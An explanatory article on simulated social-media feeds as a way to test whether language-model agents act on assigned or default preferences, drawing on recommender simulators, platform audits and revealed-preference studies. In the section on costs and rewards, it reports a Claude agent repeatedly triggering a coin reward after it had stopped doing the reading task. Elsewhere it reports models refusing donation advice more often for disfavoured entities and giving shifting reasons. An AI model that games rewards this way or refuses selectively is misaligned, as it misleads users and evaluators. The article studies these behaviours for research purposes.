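# Using simulated recommendation feeds to test whether AI agents act on stated preferences

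## What a simulated feed test is

In a simulated feed test, a researcher gives an AI agent a set of likes and dislikes, places it in an imitation of a social media or video feed, and records whether the items it opens, likes and skips match those preferences. The test has no standard benchmark yet. It draws on two older lines of work, the evaluation of recommendation algorithms and the auditing of social media platforms.

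A feed is a sequence of posts or videos that a service shows a user one at a time or page by page, such as TikTok's stream of short videos or the home page of X (formerly Twitter). The recommender is the algorithm that chooses and orders what the feed shows. *Autonomous Information Seeking*, a survey of the field by Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026), describes the classical recommender as one that converts a user's past clicks, ratings and purchases into a numerical representation and returns a ranked list of items. It can infer that a user likes cooking from the cooking videos they have watched, without being told.

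The agent in these tests is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, connected to software that passes it the content of the feed and carries out the actions it chooses. The model usually receives text, such as the words of a post, the author's name and perhaps the number of likes, and returns the name of an action. Some simulators replace each video with a written summary. The agent also receives a persona, a written description of the user it should act as. A persona may give an age, a city and a political outlook, or it may describe tastes. A taste that the researcher writes into the persona is an assigned preference. If the assigned preferences are a liking for cooking clips and a dislike of celebrity gossip, the test is whether an observer could infer them from the agent's actions.

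### One cycle of the test

The feed shows the agent a clip of someone folding dumplings. Each showing of an item to the agent is called an exposure. The software sends the model the persona and a description of the clip, and the model picks an action, perhaps a like. A program carries out the like and logs it with the clip. The recommender uses the new like to choose the next item, which might be another dumpling clip or news of an actor's divorce. After many exposures, the researcher sorts the logged items into cooking, gossip and everything else, and assesses the agent's adherence, which is how closely its treatment of each category fits the persona.

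The log has to include the items the agent ignored, because an agent that liked no gossip clips may have skipped every one or never been shown any.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran this cycle on the live platform X. For each post, their software took the text and other details from the page displayed in the browser and sent them, with the persona, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o in a single request. The model chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post. The software performed the action in the browser, logged it with the model's written reasoning, and moved to the next post. A post counted as an exposure once the browser had displayed it and the software had logged it, however briefly it stayed on the screen.

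Their notation separates the recommender, which supplies the items in a log, from the agent, which supplies the actions. Call the item shown at step *t* *Z*ₜ and the agent's action *B*ₜ. The history *H*ₜ₋₁ is the list of all item–action pairs before that step. The recommender *A* takes this history and a set of signals *S* that the platform can observe or infer about the account, such as a declared birth date, and returns a probability for each item it might show next. The agent's behaviour is a policy *π*, which takes the item and returns a probability for each action. In practice, *π* is the language model plus its persona. Each new pair joins the history, so the items *A* shows later depend on the agent's earlier actions. Researchers call this the feedback loop.

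In some studies, an agent's actions have no immediate effect on its feed. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) gave each simulated X user a fresh random sample of 40 posts at each of 20 steps, and the model decided how to respond to all 40 in one request. On the real X, Morosini and colleagues kept the feed fixed during each session of about ten minutes, so the agent's likes could change only what it saw in later sessions.

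### Three uses of the same apparatus

Researchers have built this cycle for different purposes, and the purpose decides which part they hold fixed.

A recommender test uses simulated users in place of people, so a developer can compare algorithms without trying each on the public. An early example is Agent4Rec, which Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) describe in *On Generative Agents in Recommendation*. It had 1,000 agents with personas based on real people's film ratings. The agents saw four films per page, for up to five pages, and rated their satisfaction with the recommender from 1 to 10 when they left. With the agents' profiles held constant, random recommendations scored an average of 2.93, a list of the most popular films 3.42, and the best of three algorithms that learn from ratings 3.85. Developers expect the same ordering from human audiences, which is some reason to trust the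 method, but a model trained on a lot of text about films could produce it without resembling any particular viewer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether each agent could pick out films that the person it was modeled on had watched. The agents classified about 69% of films correctly when half of those offered were unwatched, and between 62% and 67% when the unwatched share was higher. This is close to testing whether an agent acts on its preferences, but a recommender test needs the agent to resemble a person, including the person's lapses. Someone who likes cooking and dislikes gossip will still click on a scandal now and then, so a simulated user that never does is a poor copy of that person, even if it follows its persona perfectly. Later work still finds the resemblance lacking. *OmniSimulator* (2026), which trains small models to imitate users of short-video platforms, describes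 existing models as relying on "shallow behavioral priors" instead of the user's actual state of mind.

A platform audit reverses this arrangement. The auditor studies a real recommender, whose workings are secret, to learn what it shows to whom. Auditors have long used "sock puppets", accounts they control and train to resemble a certain kind of user through automated likes, views and searches (*AutoLike*, 2025). *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) reports an audit similar to the cooking example, in which each bot had an interest in food, gaming or both and watched about 500 videos a day. Most such accounts follow scripts. A bot scripted to watch food videos and skip the rest cannot fail to act on its preference, so scripted audits provide very little evidence about adherence, though they are informative about recommenders.

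Morosini and colleagues replaced the script with a language model. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024, with 80 accounts for each of 14 personas. Accounts with the same persona had the same instructions and differed only in what the platform could detect, such as the user's apparent age or location. The researchers measured the content shown to the accounts, over 200,000 exposures in all, and found that X's algorithmic feed carried more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts than its chronological one. They argue that the model's own biases cancel out in comparisons between accounts with the same persona, because every account shares them. This kind of audit can work even if the agent follows its persona badly, provided that it does so in the same way on every account.

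An agent test lacks this protection because it measures the agent's own behaviour. The researcher should hold the feed fixed and vary the persona. For example, one copy of the agent is given a persona that likes cooking and dislikes gossip, another is given the opposite tastes, and both see the same clips in the same order. Any difference between their logs then comes from the persona or from chance.

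The closest published experiment to such a test does not use a feed. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked three of Anthropic's Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let each one explore a virtual building with four rooms of letters. One room held letters on the model's stated interests, and the others held coding problems, repetitive chores and hostile criticism. When there were no rewards or penalties, Claude Sonnet 4 spent an average of 54.7% of its reading on its stated interests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 spent 26%, close to the 25% expected from an even spread. The experiment used the models' own preferences, whereas a feed test would assign them. The models also toured all four rooms before choosing, whereas an agent using a feed sees one item or page at a time and the recommender decides what comes next.

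Most of the evidence on simulated feeds therefore comes from recommender tests and platform audits, which weren't designed to study the agent. The categories can overlap. *PersonaAct* (2026), for example, simulates short-video users to audit filter bubbles, the narrowing of what a recommender shows a person, on the grounds that conventional sock puppets don't behave enough like people.

### Why the result matters

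People have started to let agents browse for them. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October 2026 update that lets ChatGPT act inside a user's open browser tabs. Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up* reports that OpenAI has also introduced a feature that lets its agents help users choose and pay for purchases, but that DoorDash and Uber have seen few orders from agents so far. Someone who tells a shopping agent what they like and dislike is assigning it preferences, and the agent will often apply them to a page that a recommender has already sorted.

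Simulated users are also becoming a common research tool. Lin and colleagues counted between 27 and 30 papers on agents in recommender systems in 2024 and between 90 and 93 in 2025. The share that used agents as simulated users rose from 13.3% (about four papers) to 24.7% (more than twenty). If the agents in such studies drift from their personas towards whatever the underlying model tends to choose, a thousand simulated viewers may all behave like the same viewer. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) argues for systematic checks on this before anyone uses such populations in social simulations.

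Simulated feeds can also help researchers judge how far to trust what a model states about itself. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, note that early attempts to measure the values of language models relied heavily on survey-style questions. Their comparison of 24 models found that the match between the values a model endorses and the choices it makes depends heavily on how the researcher elicits each of them. A feed makes it easy to collect low-stakes choices to compare with a model's answers. An assigned taste for cooking clips is a weaker case than a value the model professes as its own, because an agent that ignores the taste has failed to follow an instruction, and its other statements may still be reliable.

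### From a log to a preference

Suppose the log records that the agent liked many cooking clips and hardly any gossip. To conclude that the agent acts on its assigned preferences, a researcher has to make three inferences, and any one of them can be wrong even if the other two are right.

The researcher has to infer that the actions express the preference. The same model might favour cooking over gossip without a persona, in which case the instruction had no effect. Other parts of the prompt can also generate actions. Morosini and colleagues nudged their agents to act on at least one post in every five, so that X's recommender had enough activity to base its recommendations on. That is sensible in an audit, but in an agent test, a run of five gossip clips would press the agent to engage with something it supposedly dislikes, and the log would record this as interest. Tagliabue and Dung state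 that their own experiment assumes the behaviour reflects the model's preferences, and not a tendency to please people or safeguards that its developer installed.

An agent also doesn't necessarily act on a preference just because it is in the prompt. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own ranking of 16 values as a standing instruction, then posed moral dilemmas. The instructions rarely brought the models' choices closer to their rankings and often moved them further away. The cooking agent has only two video preferences to follow, and earlier work that Mahajan and colleagues cite found that such instructions helped more with three values than with six. The cooking agent may well do better, but this is a guess that still needs to be tested.

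The measure also has to capture interest. A like is a fairly direct sign of it. Opening the replies under a gossip post is harder to interpret, since people do that out of both enjoyment and irritation. Time spent on a post is harder still, and Morosini and colleagues chose not to treat it as a sign of an agent's attention, because the model has to process a post even to ignore it, and the delay mostly reflects how long it takes to compute an answer.

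Finally, the recommender must not have produced the pattern by itself. Li and colleagues showed how easily it can by randomly assigning agents to different versions of a feed. All the agents ran on the same small model, with personas that gave age, gender and education. When each 40-post feed had two extra news posts at random positions, news drew an estimated 7.6% of the agents' actions. When the same two posts were in first and third place, the estimate was 40.8%, so those logs alone would suggest that the agents strongly preferred news.

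The agents' personas affected engagement with news far less than adding the two posts did. The widest demographic gap was between agents with doctorates and agents with only some high school, whose engagement differed by a factor of about 1.2. Adding the two posts at random positions multiplied engagement more than eightfold over the unmodified feed. Li and colleagues did not assign the agents a taste for or against news, and an explicit dislike might have influenced their behavior more than education level did. Even so, counting actions by topic could not have separated the effect of the agents' tastes from the effect of the posts' placement.

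## What it means for an agent to act on a preference

When the cooking agent skips a clip about an actor's divorce, the log records the skip but not its cause. Whether the skip counts as acting on a preference depends partly on what "preference" means, and researchers use the word in four senses.

An assigned preference, such as the cooking agent's dislike of gossip, is one the researcher gives the agent. A default preference is the pattern of choices a model shows when nobody has assigned it a preference. These terms describe where a preference comes from, while "stated" and "revealed" describe how a researcher finds out about it. A stated preference is what the agent says it prefers, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from the agent's choices.

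One prompt in *Value Leakage* (2026) has a model rate an activity from 0 (would detest it) to 100 (would love it). If a cooking agent rates gossip low while its persona is in place, it may only be repeating the persona. Without the persona, the same question is about the model's own taste.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another. That definition is enough for a feed test, and it leaves open whether a model is conscious or can feel pleasure.

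In a hypothetical example, an agent with the cooking persona skips 90% of gossip clips. The researcher then shows the same clips to the same model without a persona. If it skips only 50% of the gossip clips, about the same rate as for other clips, the avoidance came from the prompt. If it skips 70%, the prompt and the model's default preference both contributed. If it still skips 90%, the skipping mostly reflects the default. This last result doesn't show that the model ignores its persona, because a model that follows its persona but already avoids gossip would behave the same way. The researcher could test this by assigning a persona that loves gossip. If the model then starts opening gossip clips, it can follow an assigned preference that conflicts with its default.

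### From choices to preferences

Economists developed the idea of revealed preference to study what people want without relying on what they say, which often differs from what they do. Applied to a feed, the idea lets an observer conclude that an agent prefers what it chose if the agent had real alternatives, the choice had some consequence for it, its choices were consistent with each other, and no instruction dictated the choice.

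Each premise rules out another explanation for the agent's behavior. An agent without alternatives hasn't chosen anything, and an agent that faces no consequences may only be producing a plausible answer. Inconsistent choices may be random or depend on where items appeared on the page. An agent that was following an order has shown obedience, but not necessarily a preference.

The argument also assumes that the agent understood what it was choosing. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) address this problem for medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* A model that declares a patient healthy may assign the disease a low probability, or it may assign a fairly high probability but give little weight to missing the disease. The decision alone doesn't show which. Yamin and colleagues therefore ask the model for the probability of disease in one request and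 for its decision in another, then calculate how much weight on each kind of error would best explain the decisions given those probabilities.

The same ambiguity arises in a feed of short text descriptions. An agent that skips a cooking clip titled "You won't believe what she put in the pan" could be following its persona faithfully but mistaking the clip for gossip. A researcher can check for this by asking the model, in a separate request, what each clip is about.

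### Real alternatives

When a feed shows one clip at a time, the agent can like the current clip or move on to one it has not seen, so skipping a cooking clip might mean that it expects a better one. If the recommender serves only gossip, the agent cannot choose anything else.

Tagliabue and Dung first gave the agent a tour of their virtual building, so that each later choice was between options it already knew. In each room, the agent read the first 25 words of every letter and wrote a short impression, which the software kept in the agent's prompt for the rest of the session. A feed that shows a page of clips at once comes closer to this kind of choice than a feed that shows one clip at a time.

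The option to do nothing also matters. Mahajan and colleagues measured its effect by varying the answers that 24 models could give. They obtained a stated ranking of 16 values from abstract pairwise comparisons, and a second ranking from choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. In the forced format, the model had to pick one of two options. In the expanded format, it could also answer that the two were equal or that the answer depended on the situation. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

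When the models had to choose a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models. When they could give neutral answers to the abstract questions but not to the dilemmas, it rose markedly, for example from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Mahajan and colleagues explain that the neutral answers filtered out comparisons on which the model had no firm view. When the models could be neutral in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they declined to choose so often that few decisive answers remained to rank. Even in the abstract comparisons, between 48.2% and 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model.

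The same model can appear to act on its stated values or to ignore them, depending on whether it may abstain. A feed has the same problem because skipping a clip is the closest thing to a neutral answer. A skip may express dislike or indifference, and an agent that skips nearly everything leaves too few likes to compare. Morosini and colleagues nudge the agent to act on at least one post in five, which pushes it towards forced choice. Two researchers could measure different adherence in the same agent because one required more activity.

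### Consequences for the chooser

Many studies that claim to observe revealed preferences only pose hypothetical cases. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers to general questions with their answers to specific scenarios. In one scenario, the model controlled a trolley heading towards five people and had to decide whether to divert it, killing one person instead. Wang and colleagues object that the model had no plausible reason to think it faced such a choice, so the experiment compared one kind of stated preference with another. The objection applies equally to the dilemmas Mahajan and colleagues used.

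Wang and colleagues instead made models carry out whatever they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers in three experiments, each with a series of choices between two options.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter version of a task and one twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. When output lengths were the same, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This difference was larger in more capable models. A general preference for writing less would not explain it, because that would have affected both kinds of task equally.

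In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 200. Most came from Quora, but 20 were "leisure" questions. To create those, the researchers let models write whatever they liked, which was usually contemplative prose on subjects such as memory or attention, and then wrote questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all other types. Requests for recommendations and for ethical judgments ranked low for all 20 models. The gap between a model's most and least preferred types typically exceeded 600 Elo points, which means the model would choose the former over the latter in about 97% of direct comparisons.

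The last experiment used professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work. Models favoured tasks in professional, scientific and technical services over those in real estate and retail. To save money, the researchers cut each response off after 300 tokens (words or parts of words), but the models weren't told this before they chose.

These results are good evidence that models have default preferences over tasks, and that different models share many of them. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79 for question types and between 0.5 and 0.6 for occupational sectors. It is less clear what the models were responding to, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some unlabeled feature of the questions could have driven the choices. They did not test gossip, but they found that models had a strong aversion to obscene questions and a slight one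 to culturally specific questions. Celebrity news is often one or both, so a default dislike of gossip would not be surprising.

In most simulated feeds, choices have much smaller consequences. If the researcher has fixed the sequence of clips in advance, a like changes nothing the agent will later see or do. If the recommender responds to likes, the agent gets more of what it liked and has to process it. A researcher could come closer to the design of *AI Revealed Preferences* by requiring the agent to read the full transcript of any clip it opens and write a comment on it. Whether such work matters to a model is unknown, but the choice would at least determine what the model does next.

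Tagliabue and Dung tested how prices and rewards affected their agents' choices. In one condition, agents started with 200 coins and paid 20 to enter the room with letters on the model's stated interests, or two to enter the room with hostile criticism. In another, they earned two coins for entering the preferred room and 20 for entering the critical room. The table gives the average number of letters each model read per session.

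| Model | Entry costs: preferred | Entry costs: critical | Entry rewards: preferred | Entry rewards: critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

Opus 4 read more of the preferred letters in both conditions, though only slightly more when the critical room paid ten times as much. The two Sonnet models switched to the critical room once it paid well. This could mean that their stated interests were weak, or that they took the coins to be the point of the exercise, since nobody had told them what the coins were for. Some sessions support the second explanation. One Sonnet 4 agent kept triggering the reward long after it had stopped reading letters, and collected 1,162 coins. It wrote in its diary that there was "something almost magnetic" about the criticism in that room,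 so someone who had only the diary would have inferred an interest in criticism.

### Consistency across choices

If an agent picks cooking over gossip, gossip over football, and football over cooking, no ranking of the three can explain its choices. Wang and colleagues measured consistency by the probability that three randomly chosen items form a cycle like this. More capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle probability for the Quora-style questions.

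Cycles can also arise when a model favours whichever option it reads first. To separate the appeal of an option from its position, Wang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into ratings. On the Elo scale, it gives the probability that a model picks option A over option B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_A − E_B + α)/400)),

where E_A and E_B are the ratings of the two options and α is the advantage that A gets from its position. If the two options are equally attractive, an α of 200 means that the model picks the one in the favoured position about 76% of the time. Several models had a bias at least this strong. When the researchers left those models out, the correlation for the Quora-style questions weakened to −0.60, and for the occupational tasks it fell to −0.25, which chance could easily explain. Some of the apparent growth in consistency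 may therefore reflect weaker position bias in the stronger models.

Feeds make it especially easy to mistake the effect of an item's position for a preference, because every feed puts something first. In one simulation, news attracted far more engagement at the top of the page than at random positions. A researcher who shows the same clips in several orders can tell whether an agent that seems to like cooking still chooses the cooking clips when they move.

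Even very consistent choices may not carry over to other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries or policies. For each model and subject, they fitted a single ranking to some of the choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time in every case. But when they used the models' preferred outcomes as an incentive to perform better, they found no reliable effect, as Wang and colleagues report.

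*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap between preferences estimated from one-off decisions, of the kind behavioural economists use to measure people's attitudes, and preferences inferred from how the same models play strategic games. The models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment in the one-off decisions than in the games. A questionnaire about tastes therefore can't replace a record of what the agent does in the feed, and that record may not predict what the agent would do while shopping.

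### Instructions that dictate the choice

The hardest premise to satisfy is that the agent has not been instructed, and one of the largest recent simulations shows why. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies whether different recommenders narrow what people see over time. The researchers used 5,000 agents to simulate shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games. A language model wrote each agent a first-person profile from a real customer's Amazon purchases and reviews. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender offered the agent a list of products, the agent picked one or none, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the new choices.

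The prompt for each choice contains the agent's profile with the instruction to "act strictly accordingly", followed by its recent selections. One rule is "Only select an item that truly aligns with your taste and preferences." The prompt ends with a request for decisions consistent with the persona and previous interactions.

This simulation meets the other premises fairly well. The agent picks from a list and may decline every item, and its choices affect what it sees later. But when an agent with a cooperative board-game profile picks a cooperative board game, it is following its prompt. Its consistency over 15 cycles is also weak evidence of a preference, because the prompt includes its recent choices and an instruction to match them. A perfectly obedient agent would produce the same log whatever it would have chosen without the prompt. The log therefore measures compliance and can't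 show what the model prefers. That suits Yang and colleagues, who need simulated shoppers that stick to their profiles in order to study the recommender.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on their preferences without being told to. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, tested five unnamed models from two providers. They first asked each model which it preferred in every pair of 72 entities to which a user might donate money. They also asked for a direct ranking of half the entities, and the two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. They then measured behaviour in separate conversations, so the earlier answers could not influence the later ones.

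The strongest result was for donation advice. When a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to, all five models recommended the ones they preferred, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to distribute, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. The question about pairs described the decision as subjective, which Slama and colleagues note may have implicitly permitted the models to use their own preferences.

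Refusals followed the same pattern, but less closely. The models often declined to give donation advice, and the software repeated the question until it got an answer. All five models needed more attempts when the question involved entities they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three of them also changed their reasons for refusing, calling the donation a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals for the entities they liked most, but only 51% to 61% for those they liked least.

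Preferences had much less influence on how well the models performed. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no reading questions from a benchmark called BoolQ and told them that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the beneficiary, but by less than one percentage point. One showed signs of the opposite, and two showed no significant relationship. On longer agentic tasks, the researchers found no evidence that preferences affected performance. However, *Value Leakage* reports that models' persistence in an agentic task depended on who would receive the resulting donation, so this null result may not hold for every task or measure.

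Liking a clip is more like giving advice than answering a reading question, because liking and advising both involve selecting something. The results of Slama and colleagues therefore suggest that a feed is a reasonable place to look for a model's preferences, but that a preference visible in likes may not affect how hard the model works.

### Lasting tastes on a network of agents

Uninstructed preferences could also appear as habits, such as returning to cooking content week after week. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, looked for lasting interests on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents that is similar to Reddit. The researchers gave the agents no instructions. They used ten weeks of posts and comments from the roughly 80,000 agents that had been active at least five times.

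They trained recommenders on the first nine weeks and tested whether each could predict which new forums an agent would join in the tenth. Recommenders that learn each agent's interests did not reliably beat one that suggests the most popular forums to everybody, although they should if those interests are stable. A list of the ten most popular forums captured 2.32% of the new forums that agents went on to use. BPR-MF, a standard method that learns a numerical profile of each agent, captured 1.53%. The best of the nine methods, which recommends forums that tend to share members with those the agent already uses, captured 2.36%, and its difference from the popularity list was well within chance.

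Too little data could explain the learned profiles' poor results, because the average agent had used only about two forums. Li, Han and Zhang therefore looked separately at agents with at least 100 posts and comments. The learned profiles did even worse for these agents, capturing 0.24% of new forums, compared with 0.84% for the method based on shared membership.

The short public descriptions that many agents have were of little use either. One agent, for example, describes itself as a "crypto-native entity". Matching these descriptions to forum content captured 0.11% of the new forums, and adding them to the best method did not consistently improve it.

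This is some evidence that agents without assigned tastes do not develop tastes a recommender can learn, but the study's design limits how far it goes. The test excluded every forum an agent had already used, so it would not have counted the very stable interest of an agent that posted in the same cooking forum every day for ten weeks. The data also don't record what each agent saw, so an agent may have stayed out of a forum because it never came across it. About 37% of the active agents had no description, and the rest typically had one of only 33 characters. Li, Han and Zhang present weak preferences as a hypothesis. They point out that owners don't have to specify an agent's tastes in content, that many agents share the same underlying models, and that an agent's memory between sessions is limited.

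A persona in a feed test differs in most of these respects. It states a taste explicitly, and the software includes it in the prompt for every choice. Evidence from Moltbook therefore can't show whether the cooking agent will follow its persona. It does suggest that there may be little reason to expect a taste for cooking to last if the researcher deletes the persona halfway through.

### What an assigned preference can show

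Assigning an agent a preference violates the premise that no instruction dictates its choice, even if the prompt is milder than the one Yang and colleagues used. A persona that only mentions a love of cooking still invites the model to play someone who loves cooking. A feed test with assigned preferences can therefore support the claim that, with a particular persona and prompt, the agent adhered to its assigned tastes in how it treated the clips.

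The wording of the prompt affects what kind of adherence a simulated feed tests. An instruction to select only matching clips mainly tests whether the agent can recognise a match. If the persona includes a liking for cooking among a dozen other facts, and the only instruction is to choose the next action, the agent also has to apply that preference without a reminder. The second version is closer to what a shopping agent has to do.

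Researchers can't assume that an agent will follow an assigned preference, even a narrow and precise one. Yamin and colleagues told models how to weigh missed diagnoses against false alarms, then compared those weights with the ones they estimated from the models' later decisions. They tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and all of them had trouble applying the requested weights. The models also had trouble describing the weights that best explained their own decisions. A similar method could work for the cooking agent. A researcher could assign a mild dislike of gossip to one agent and a strong dislike to another, then check whether the second avoids gossip more.

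To support a claim about the model's own preferences, the researcher has to remove the persona, because an assigned taste may affect more than the choices it concerns. In a separate experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave models a questionnaire on wellbeing and changed the prompt in ways that should have made no difference, such as telling them to assume a dislike of cats. These changes generally altered the answers. The researcher also has to give the choices some consequence, vary the order of the clips, and leave out any instruction to favour a topic.

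Runs with assigned preferences can still provide weak evidence about the model's own preferences. Suppose an agent follows its persona on 90% of the relevant clips when the persona loves cooking, but on only 60% when the persona loves gossip. The model may have a default preference that works against the gossip persona. It may also find gossip harder to recognise from a short description. The researcher would have to rule out this second explanation before concluding anything about what the model likes.

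## How a simulated feed is built

A simulated feed combines a platform, made up of a catalogue of items, a recommender and a log, with a user, played by a language model that has a persona, a memory, a list of permitted actions and a rule for when to leave. Any of these parts can change how often the cooking agent appears to follow its persona.

Three systems for testing recommenders show the range of designs. The oldest is Agent4Rec, a film simulator that Zhang and colleagues built in 2023, and the papers on the other two cite it as a predecessor. *SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to short videos. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes A/B Agent, which shows film posters as well as text to the model and lets it move between pages.

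| | Agent4Rec | SimTok | A/B Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Films from MovieLens-1M, a public set of ratings | Over 4,000 short videos from a Chinese platform | 3,952 films from MovieLens-1M, plus fashion products from Amazon |
| Agents | 1,000 | 20 | No figure in the main text |
| Display | Four films per page, up to five pages | Five videos per round, one after another | Five items at a time from a list of 20 |
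| Actions | Watch or ignore, rate, next page, leave | Watch, like, comment, collect, skip, dislike | Click, watch, rate, change page, leave |
| Recommender | Random, most popular, or one of three that learn from ratings | One of two that learn, retrained on the agents' feedback | Random, most popular, or one of three that learn from ratings |
| Check on realism | Comparison with the ratings of the people behind the agents | Narrowing feeds and the agents' explanations | Ranking of recommenders, compared with their accuracy on held-out data |

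### The catalogue and its labels

The catalogue is the pool of items the recommender can choose from. *RecoWorld* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint for simulators written mostly by researchers at Meta, recommends using real content wherever possible, because having simulated users react to simulated content combines two approximations and makes the resulting behaviour harder to trust.

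Real content can be a problem because the model may already be familiar with it. Zhang and colleagues wanted familiar films, so that agents would not invent facts about unknown ones. They gave the model each film's title, asked it to pick one of 18 genres, and removed the films it got wrong. But a model familiar with a film is also familiar with its reputation. The agents gave very few ratings of one or two stars, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because the agents avoided bad films in advance. Unfamiliar clips are better for testing adherence, because the agent has to judge them by what the feed shows.

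Each clip also needs a topic label so that evaluators can tell whether a like fits the persona. The SimTok catalogue has labels at three levels, with 21 broad categories, 55 narrower ones and 232 narrower still. A video might be labelled sport, football and Manchester United. Sukiennik and colleagues describe an agent with an interest in history that watched a video about Soviet leaders, then skipped the next history video because it was not about Soviet leaders. The skip contradicts the persona if it is scored by broad category, but at a finer level it looks like the agent's taste has become more specific.

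A clip of a film star making pasta on a talk show is both cooking and celebrity content, and the cooking agent's persona doesn't settle which matters more. The researcher can give such a clip both labels and report results for the clear cases separately. People, or at least a different model, should assign the labels before the run. If the tested model labels the clips itself, it will make the same mistakes in labelling as in browsing, and the errors will not show up in the score.

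### How an item reaches the agent

SimTok describes each video in text, giving its title, a tag, three category labels and its creator's popularity. Sukiennik and colleagues defend this by arguing that real recommenders often use the same kind of information instead of processing the video. That is a reasonable defence for the simulated recommender, but a human viewer watches the video. Text descriptions also make it too easy for the agent to follow its stated preferences. If a description includes "celebrity gossip" and the persona lists that as a dislike, the agent only has to match the two phrases.

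A/B Agent shows information about films in two stages. The home page shows each film's poster, title, rating and genre. If the agent clicks on a film, a second page adds a plot summary, the release date, the director and the cast, and the agent can then watch the film, rate it or go back. This distinguishes clicking to find out more from choosing to watch. If an agent whose persona dislikes gossip opens an ambiguous clip, finds that it is gossip and goes back, it has arguably followed its persona well, but a simulator with only one page would record the click as interest.

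The posters seem to affect what the agents choose, though the evidence is indirect. Zhang, Li and colleagues added the agents' clicks to the data used to train several recommenders, then measured how well each one predicted real users' behaviour, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one of them, DeepFM, the score rose from 0.7520 to 0.7541 with clicks from agents that had seen posters, and fell to 0.7501 with clicks from agents that had not. The differences are small, but click-prediction researchers treat a gain of 0.001 as meaningful.

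Liu and colleagues compare three ways of presenting a short video to a model. Text is flexible and makes the most of a language model's reasoning, but it can lose a video's mood, music or sarcasm. A model that takes in images and sound directly can pick these up, but such models typically reason less well, and video takes up far more of the prompt. The third option replaces each video with a short code, with similar codes for similar videos. The model needs further training to read the codes, which is a serious drawback in an agent test because the training could change the preferences under study.

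A screenshot or a few frames from each clip is a compromise between text and full video. A screenshot includes the page layout, so a large thumbnail or a high like count might attract the agent whatever the topic. A researcher could show the agent the same clips once as plain descriptions without category labels and once as frames. If the cooking agent avoids gossip only in the text version, it may be failing to recognise gossip in the frames.

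### Writing the persona

Zhang and colleagues built each Agent4Rec persona from a real person's ratings. They picked 25 films the person had rated at random, counted ratings of three or more as likes and lower ratings as dislikes, and had ChatGPT summarise the person's tastes. They added three traits, each with three levels: activity (how many films the person had rated), conformity (how close the person's ratings were to the average) and diversity (how many genres the person watched). They left out name, age, gender and occupation because they thought taste could be inferred well enough from viewing history.

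Sukiennik and colleagues invented their users instead. Each SimTok persona specifies the user's age, gender, phone price, three initial interests and the development level of their city. It also includes either a motive for using the app, such as escapism, or random scores on five personality traits.

Every extra fact in a persona gives the agent another reason to act. One SimTok agent skipped a video about digital products because the title suggested a cheap phone and its persona was willing to spend 2,000 to 3,000 yuan on one. If the researcher had been testing whether the agent acted on a taste for technology, this skip would have counted against it, even though the agent was following another part of its persona.

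The activity trait is a particular concern because it changes how many positive actions an agent takes. In A/B Agent, agents with low, medium and high activity averaged 3.2, 4.0 and 5.8 clicks. In Agent4Rec, the three groups no longer differed in activity when the researchers removed the traits from the prompt. A more active cooking agent may like more cooking clips and more gossip clips, so personas that differ in taste should have the same activity level.

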